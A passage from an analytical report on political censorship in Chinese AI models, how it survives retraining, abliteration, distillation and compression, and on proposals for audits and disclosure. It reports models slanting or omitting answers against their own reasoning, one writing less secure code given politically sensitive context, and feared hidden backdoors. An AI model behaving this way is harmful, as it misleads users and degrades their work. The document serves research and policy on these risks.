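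NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on DeepSeek's V3 model. When researchers asked it in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", it gave balanced information, but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. DeepSeek's team helped build NurAI, so it is not a typical case of an independent developer downloading a model.

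Kimi's answers differed depending on how users reached the model. The researchers asked the downloadable version of Kimi-K2-Thinking three times to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, and it offered none. The version on Kimi's international website, which could search the web, recommended two. One was an international programme, which varied between answers. The other, listed first in response to all six prompts the researchers tried, was a study tour of southern Xinjiang that the model attributed to Hong Kong Baptist University. The model did not mention the tour's other organiser, Beijing Normal University, which has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on publicity for foreigners.

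Colville and colleagues regard this as steering users toward officially approved contacts. The Xinjiang result stands out because similar requests about Tibetan and Taiwanese culture produced several international sources. But the researchers think the two versions of Kimi probably differ because the online version has access to outside sources. If so, Kimi may have recommended the tour because it ranked high in a search, without anyone having trained the model to recommend it.

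### Why retraining leaves residues

Retraining gives a model new examples and adjusts its parameters until it handles them as the developer wants, but it does not find and delete the earlier political training. A question that differs from the new examples can still produce the old answer, which plausibly explains NurAI's response to a stray apostrophe.

Many attempts to remove censorship also target only refusals. After R1's release, developers published "abliterated" versions, altered so that the model would stop refusing questions. But refusals were a small part of the problem. According to ChinaFile, three researchers at the University of Southern California put more than 600 politically sensitive questions to R1, and fewer than 2 per cent got no answer. More than 11 per cent of the answers did not match the question or the model's own reasoning. A model that no longer refuses can still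 give the answers it was trained to give, and Colville and colleagues found official framing in answers from the "uncensored" versions.

The American company Perplexity attempted something more thorough. Within weeks of R1's release, it published a version from which it said it had removed both political censorship and pro-Beijing bias. Colville and colleagues found that none of the retrained models they tested was completely free of the guidance. They think the likely reason is that removing it requires computing power, time and enough knowledge of China to recognise subtle slants. A developer who asks only about Tiananmen may conclude that Qwen2.5 is free of guidance.

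The EU's AI Act may add to the problem because it places heavier duties on a company that substantially retrains a model than on one that merely deploys it. The researchers argue that this gives companies a reason to leave the model unchanged. Developers also often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. Some retrained Chinese models have become censored again after compression, perhaps because rounding the numbers wiped out small changes from the retraining.

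Developers can also add their own restrictions. The Indian company Ola appeared to have adapted R1 soon after its release, according to China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025). Its version answered questions about China that DeepSeek's refused, but it refused questions critical of the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 described abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but when asked in Arabic, it called the same information unreliable. Though still bad for users, Ola's case in particular fits Cook's argument poorly, because the company seems to have loosened Beijing's controls and added others that suited India's government.

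### Training a new model on a censored model's answers

Developers can use a Chinese model without building on its parameters by distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested whether distillation also passes on censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The company trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on answers from DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

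CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a prompt about China with a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four other companies judged the answers. DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student model distilled from it said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, wrote that DeepSeek's answers on sensitive questions were seven standard deviations from what would be expected. The student behaved like the American model it started from.

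The experiment did not test the carry-over that Cook describes, though Semafor presents its result as undercutting Washington's fear that Chinese models spread Chinese political ideas. The student was an American model that had never had China's restrictions, whereas a developer who builds on Qwen or DeepSeek starts with those restrictions already in the parameters.

CTGT had also kept sensitive Chinese subjects out of the training material, which consisted of finance tasks. It wanted to know whether censorship could spread through unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, student models picked up traits such as a favourite animal from a teacher model's number sequences, but mainly when teacher and student were the same model, according to Nature Asia. CTGT used two different models, so its negative result is consistent with that research. The result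 is reassuring for an American bank that wants to use DeepSeek to help train an American model in finance. It is little evidence about Chinese student models or training material that includes politics, and CTGT tested only one pair of models.

### Does censorship cost Chinese models users?

ChinaFile argues that censorship has done little to slow the adoption of Chinese models abroad. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses mostly need answers to questions such as "Where is my order?" and choose whichever model works for that. Colville and colleagues report that when Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models, surveyed 292 European AI users in early 2025, 87 per cent were willing to use Chinese models.

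In CrowdStrike's 2025 test, R1 wrote less secure code when given politically sensitive context, which is the best reason to doubt that business use is free of political risk. If the increase of up to 50 per cent is relative, as it appears to be, the rate of insecure code would rise from the usual 19 per cent to about 28 per cent at worst. A programmer working for a Tibetan charity could therefore receive worse code without asking a political question. The result does not show that DeepSeek intended this, because training a model to treat Tibet as a sensitive subject might unintentionally affect its other work.

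Contrary to ChinaFile's case, an East Asia Forum article summarised by IANS argues that political control imposes a "stability tax" on Chinese AI, because governments and users distrust censored models. It points out that Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, and that estimated downloads of its app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026.

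Neither point shows that censorship was the cause. Governments that restricted DeepSeek mostly cited data security. The download estimates, for which IANS names no source, compare a full year with half a year. Over equal periods the fall is closer to 60 per cent than 80, and 2025 included the weeks of unusually high downloads after R1's release. Download figures also leave out people who use the chatbot that comes with Huawei phones.

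DeepSeek has also lost users inside China, where its main rivals operate under the same rules. Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* reported that DeepSeek was losing ground in August 2025 while Doubao grew. 杜 and 罗's *AI App月报* (2026), a monthly review in the Beijing News, put DeepSeek's monthly users at 139 million in July 2026, down 15.9 per cent from June. Censorship cannot explain why people leave one censored app while another keeps its users. Competition on quality and features probably explains much of the decline, and may do so abroad too.

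The article's claim that consumers outside China mostly choose American products is better supported. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that at the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the global market for AI assistants, Gemini 27.7 per cent, Claude 10.3 per cent and DeepSeek less than 5 per cent. IT之家 reported these estimates in *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026).

Developers have moved the other way. OpenRouter, a service that lets them send requests to many companies' models, measures use in tokens, the small units of text that models process. In the week to 25 October 2026, a new DeepSeek model ranked first with 33.6 trillion tokens, and Chinese models led American ones for the 26th week in a row, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chu (2026) reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*,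 an article in the state-run Global Times, that Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens in a week earlier that month, compared with 18.97 trillion for American ones.

Those two totals leave out about 66 trillion of the week's 172 trillion tokens, so they may cover only the most popular models. OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market because most large enterprises, according to the East Asia Forum article, buy directly from American providers or through the big American cloud platforms. Token counts can also include enormous amounts of text that a cheap model processes in automated jobs and that no member of the public reads.

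Estimates for American companies differ for similar reasons. Martin Casado of the investment firm a16z said that 80 per cent of the start-ups approaching the firm used a Chinese open-source model. Ramp, a financial services company with more than 50,000 business customers, estimated that 0.1 per cent of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. Both could be right, because a start-up that downloads DeepSeek's model for free would not appear in Ramp's figures. ChinaFile's argument is therefore strongest for developers and East Asia Forum's for consumers.

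### From slanted answers to opinions and votes

Cook writes that a default version of DeepSeek on cheap phones "opens the door" for Beijing-aligned views to influence public opinion in democracies with approaching elections, such as Kenya and Peru. For that to happen, enough voters would have to use DeepSeek, ask it about politics, receive answers slanted on something relevant to the election, believe them and change their vote. Cook gives rough evidence of use, with DeepSeek at 11 to 15 per cent in Kenya and 6 to 10 per cent in Peru. The tests of Chinese models found slanted answers, but neither the Estonian questions nor the Policy Genome audit dealt with Kenyan or Peruvian politics.

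The studies Cook relies on do not measure whether chatbots' answers change users' opinions. Colville and colleagues write that it is "hard to tell how users will react" when a chatbot mixes facts with propaganda, since some may accept both and others may reject both. They also note that research on how chatbots affect voting has only just begun. The *Nature* study that Osmonbekov describes measured changes in models' answers. The researchers fear that these changes could make state media control more persuasive, but the study did not show that they do. Cook's wording is usually careful on this point, and a gradual effect on opinion is a reasonable hypothesis. The hypothesis is weakest for elections, because a slant on Xinjiang may matter to very few voters.

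Any effect also depends on what people would use instead. Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models, most of them American, and found that on average they refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent for five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and none of the five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no political requests at all. Switching from DeepSeek to an American model may give users more freedom, but how much depends on the model and the country.

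Another fear is that widely used models could later become tools for influence operations. This would be technically easy with a chatbot on a Chinese company's servers, because the company can change the model, its instructions or its filter at any time. Colville and colleagues report that leading Chinese services already block answers about unfolding events such as protests. A downloaded model stays as it is until its user replaces it, so an operation would need something hidden in the parameters from the start. US officials similarly worry about backdoors that could extract users' data, but Semafor reports that no solid evidence has established that such backdoors exist.

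## What does Cook ask democracies to do, and how was her commentary received?

Cook asks democracies to test AI models, make companies disclose which model a product is built on, and help developers find or build alternatives to Chinese models. She does not call for a general ban in any of her three texts from early 2026. Disclosure and independent audits are her most useful proposals, mainly because each makes up for a weakness in the other. She says little about costs or who would decide what counts as a neutral answer. Her articles have circulated among specialists and drawn a few objections from readers, but apparently no detailed published reply.

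### Proposals in three texts

In her January post in UnderReported China, Cook suggested that democratic governments in the Global South audit the AI pre-installed on imported devices, or use incentives to promote less censored alternatives. She also wanted civil society groups and researchers to test models periodically, especially before elections.

In her February article for CEPA, Cook makes only two specific requests, that democracies warn developers about carry-over and require them to disclose the base model. The longer March version has three steps. The first is to work with developers by warning them, promoting non-Chinese open models and supporting thorough retraining. The second is to require disclosure and have public authorities fund independent audits of "high-impact systems", ideally every year. The audits would cover models of every origin. The third is to teach the public,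 in schools and elsewhere, how Beijing's controls shape Chinese models' answers.

Cook credits the Swedish-funded study with one of these ideas, that public money should pay for retrained models that developers could then share. Audits also have the support of Qiu and Zhou (2025), who called for systematic auditing of widely used models in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* after testing R1 at the University of Southern California.

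### Better models for developers

Warnings cost little, and some organisations already give them. EU DisinfoLab's *Can European software built on cheap Chinese AI models be trusted?* announces a session in which Alex Colville presents the Swedish-funded study. But ignorance is only part of the problem. The Psychological Defence Agency study also cites the cost and time of retraining, and a company whose chatbot tracks parcels has little reason to spend money correcting its answers about Xinjiang. Warnings are more likely to work where political answers matter to the product, as in education or news.

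Cook reports that seven of the thirteen most capable open models were Chinese when the Swedish-funded study appeared, so non-Chinese alternatives exist. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), shows that size and price make them harder to adopt. Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 32 models, the smallest of which can run on a phone, while OpenAI's smallest open-weight model is too large for that. On OpenRouter in early 2026, the most popular Chinese models were up to 17 times cheaper than American ones. But list prices can mislead, and Remler also cites a US government test in which one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's R1 for similar performance.

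Pointing developers to existing American models would therefore not help those who need a small one. Funding small open models in more languages would help them more, but Cook doesn't say who should pay. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, mentions a US government scheme to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American models. This could give people more choice, but not necessarily less censored models, since some American models also refuse many political requests.

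Publicly funded retraining would deal with carry-over more directly. One well-retrained model could serve thousands of developers who can't afford to do the work themselves. But public money alone is not enough. Abeja's Japanese model has slants even though it was state-funded. The grant did not pay for removing them, so a funder who wanted them removed would have to require political testing.

Such a model may not be politically neutral, since whoever pays for the retraining also influences which answers it learns. Answers about Bucha can be judged on the facts, because an accurate answer has to say who killed the civilians. But no answer about Taiwan's status, or the funding government's own foreign policy, would satisfy everyone. A public project could still stick to documented facts, present disputed claims as disputed, publish its training examples and let reviewers from several countries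 test the result. These steps would not make the model neutral on everything, but outsiders could see where it leaned.

These safeguards matter because developers sometimes replace one government's restrictions with another's, as the Indian company Ola seems to have done. According to Yaqiu Wang, the China Media Project found that a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen3 echoed Beijing's preferred narratives and also softened criticism of Uganda's government.

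Retrained models also go out of date quickly. Moonshot released Kimi-K2-Thinking in November 2025 and Kimi K3 the following July. A public project would have to repeat its work for each major release, or developers would soon have to choose between an older, less censored model and a more capable new one.

### Disclosure and audits

Disclosure would help people who may be using a Chinese model without knowing it. Chinese companies often publish their models under licences that let developers build on them without naming the source, according to the Psychological Defence Agency study. Developers could name the base model at almost no expense, though doing so might put off some customers.

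Most users would learn little from the name "Qwen2.5". Even an expert would need more information, since the controls vary so much between versions of the same family. The name is more useful to an education ministry buying a tutoring app, or to researchers who find a fault in a base model and want to know which products might share it. Without test results, though, buyers might treat every Chinese model as equally suspect and every other model as safe.

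The EU's AI Act already requires some of what Cook proposes, but not all of it. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. It exempts free, open-weight models unless they pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful models. The exemption probably covers many of the models Cook worries about. Article 50 requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not which model is behind it. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, but the Act does not require regular independent audits for political slant.

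Audits are feasible. Qiu and Zhou compared DeepSeek's answers with its reasoning and found that the answers often left out or reworded sensitive material. The omissions included references to government accountability and civic mobilisation. This method can detect omissions that a reader of the answer would miss, but it works only for models that show their reasoning.

The yearly audit Cook suggests looks too infrequent. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and a much more heavily guided update in May, so an audit in February would have missed the change. Testing each major release would be better. Remler's proposal that Congress spend at least $10 million to $20 million a year on government evaluations of Chinese models gives a rough idea of the cost, though those evaluations would also cover security.

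Including models of every origin is a strength of Cook's proposal. It would provide the American comparison that the Swedish-funded study lacked and make the results harder to dismiss as anti-Chinese. The auditors would need to be independent enough to publish findings that embarrass the government paying them.

### Phones, elections and schools

The evidence that Huawei phones spread DeepSeek is thin, so an audit of imported devices could start with a cheap check of which chatbot each phone comes with. But a company can change a chatbot on its servers the day after an inspection, so the repeated tests that Cook wants from researchers suit the problem better. These tests would also need to include questions about local politics, which the studies she cites don't provide for Kenya or Peru. Civil society groups in poorer countries might have to rely on foreign donors for this work, which could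 expose them to accusations of foreign interference.

Official audits of chatbots' political answers carry another risk, because a government that conducts them may start asking for more favorable answers about itself. Cook addresses the proposal to democracies, but many of the countries on her list are rated only Partly Free. Independent testers who publish their questions and results would be safer.

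Media-literacy lessons could teach people to check a chatbot's answers against other sources or ask the question again in another language. These lessons help less with omissions, which readers can't see. Knowing about Beijing's controls also doesn't help people much if they don't realise an app runs on a Chinese model, so the lessons depend partly on disclosure.

### Government restrictions and the CNAS report

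Governments have mostly chosen a different response. By March 2025, Australia, Italy, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States had started to block DeepSeek, mostly in government settings, according to *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (Weber, 2025). Blocking the app on official devices keeps officials' data off a Chinese company's servers. It does little to stop censorship from carrying over from Chinese models into products built on them, since a ministry could block the app and still buy a product built on Qwen. Cook mentions such restrictions as one reason for DeepSeek's low use in Europe and North America, but she does not ask governments to extend them.

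A wider ban would be hard to enforce. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Washington has no legal tool for controlling open-weight models once they are public. Even with one, it could not recall existing copies. By July 2026, debate in Washington had nonetheless shifted toward banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels that name the country. Cook's disclosure rule would be more informative than a country label because it would identify the specific model, which researchers can test.

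Remler wants the US government to evaluate Chinese models much faster. The report's six recommendations are:

- The Commerce Department should publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, including tests for censorship.
- The US cybersecurity agency should issue alerts about Chinese models and set up a centre where companies share information about threats.
- The Commerce Department should write testing guidelines for American companies that host models from "foreign adversary entities".
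- The Energy Department should run classified tests of Chinese models.
- The State Department should meet allies every month to share information and coordinate action.
- The Commerce Department should report on China's AI industry twice a year.

The 72-hour target is ambitious, since by June 2026 the department had published only three assessments, each weeks or months late. Remler also thinks the threat warrants tougher measures, such as tighter export controls and investment restrictions, but argues the government needs better analysis to design them well.

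Cook and Remler both want public testing, but for different purposes. Remler is concerned with American national security and criticizes Western researchers for concentrating on American models while failing to scrutinize Chinese ones. Remler's tests would therefore do little to show whether American models have political slants of their own. Cook's audits would show this, and would give more weight to what ordinary users can learn.

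Remler's guidelines for hosts would fill a gap in Cook's plan. Hosts would test a model for ideological bias, among other things, and publish the results before offering it to customers. A few large cloud companies serve many developers and can afford the tests, so this might achieve more than warning every developer individually. Remler also lists carry-over, meaning whether a Chinese model's political alignment survives further training, among the subjects that need sustained study.

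### China's own export controls

China may also limit which models reach foreign developers. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a larger number, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Of the new entries, 14 would be banned and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, while the public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

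The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what the state classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, also reports that a model counts as large if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for capability. Stan's source for these thresholds is a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Kimi K3 exceeds the second threshold, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). But the draft exempts technology that is already public, and Moonshot published K3's parameters in July, though a successor of the same size could need a licence.

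Most of what worries Cook would continue under the draft, which exempts apps, websites and direct connections to a company's servers. DeepSeek could therefore keep running its chatbot for foreign users. The Qwen2.5 model that developers have often built on has about 7 billion parameters, far below the limit. Open-source exports would also get simplified licensing. Within about a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration, according to the CCTV-linked account. MiniMax confirmed its registration, which covers some forthcoming models, in a stock exchange notice that appears in Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

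The reported terms would mainly give Beijing a formal say over foreign access to the parameters of the most powerful new models. None of them changes what a model may say about politics. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. That risk would give even developers who don't care about censorship a practical reason to want the non-Chinese alternatives that Cook recommends.

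The draft also complicates Cook's account of Beijing's motives, because a government that cared only about spreading its views would have little reason to restrict its best models. Cheung and Wang explain China's support for open models largely by economic and security needs, such as making up for scarce computing power and helping Chinese chipmakers. But they also quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who argues that countries using these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang's argument is closer to Cook's view, though it concerns rules for technology rather than chatbots' answers about Ukraine.

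### Citations, republication and readers' objections

Cook's CEPA article circulated quickly among people who already follow China or disinformation. A week later, Yaqiu Wang cited its finding that Chinese models distort information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *China Brief*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, republished the article under Cook's name. The Geopost, a Kosovo news site, published a translation under its own byline, titled *Chinese artificial intelligence models spread propaganda globally* (2026). Cook also gave an interview on the podcast NetAskari. Her newsletter had a small readership.

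This attention doesn't independently confirm her claims. Wang, for example, cites Cook's summary of the European studies but doesn't test their findings. The most direct objections come from comments under her own posts.

One commenter on the January post in UnderReported China argues that the issue is "distribution sovereignty", not propaganda. In the commenter's view, Huawei's power comes from choosing the default chatbot, which shapes what people think to ask. This is a useful addition, but it doesn't contradict Cook, whose post is largely about defaults and proposes auditing them. The default chatbot's answers also matter politically. If DeepSeek answered political questions fully and accurately, its place on Huawei phones would be mainly a matter of competition.

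Another objection is that the West should offer its own models on competitive terms but is too greedy to do so. Cook partly agrees, since she proposed incentives for alternatives in January and promoted non-Chinese open models in March. The objection still exposes a gap in her plan, because she never explains how those models would match Chinese prices or who would cover the difference.

A reader of the March article in UnderReported China complained that Western governments do "exactly the same brainwashing" to their own citizens. Cook's best answer is her call for audits of all models "regardless of origin", which would also test American and European models for political manipulation. The existing evidence does not support "exactly the same", since American models refused far fewer of Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics than most of the Chinese models did. But those questions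 could not show how American models handle subjects that are sensitive for their own government. The complaint is a stronger objection to Cook's media-literacy proposal, which covers only Beijing's controls.
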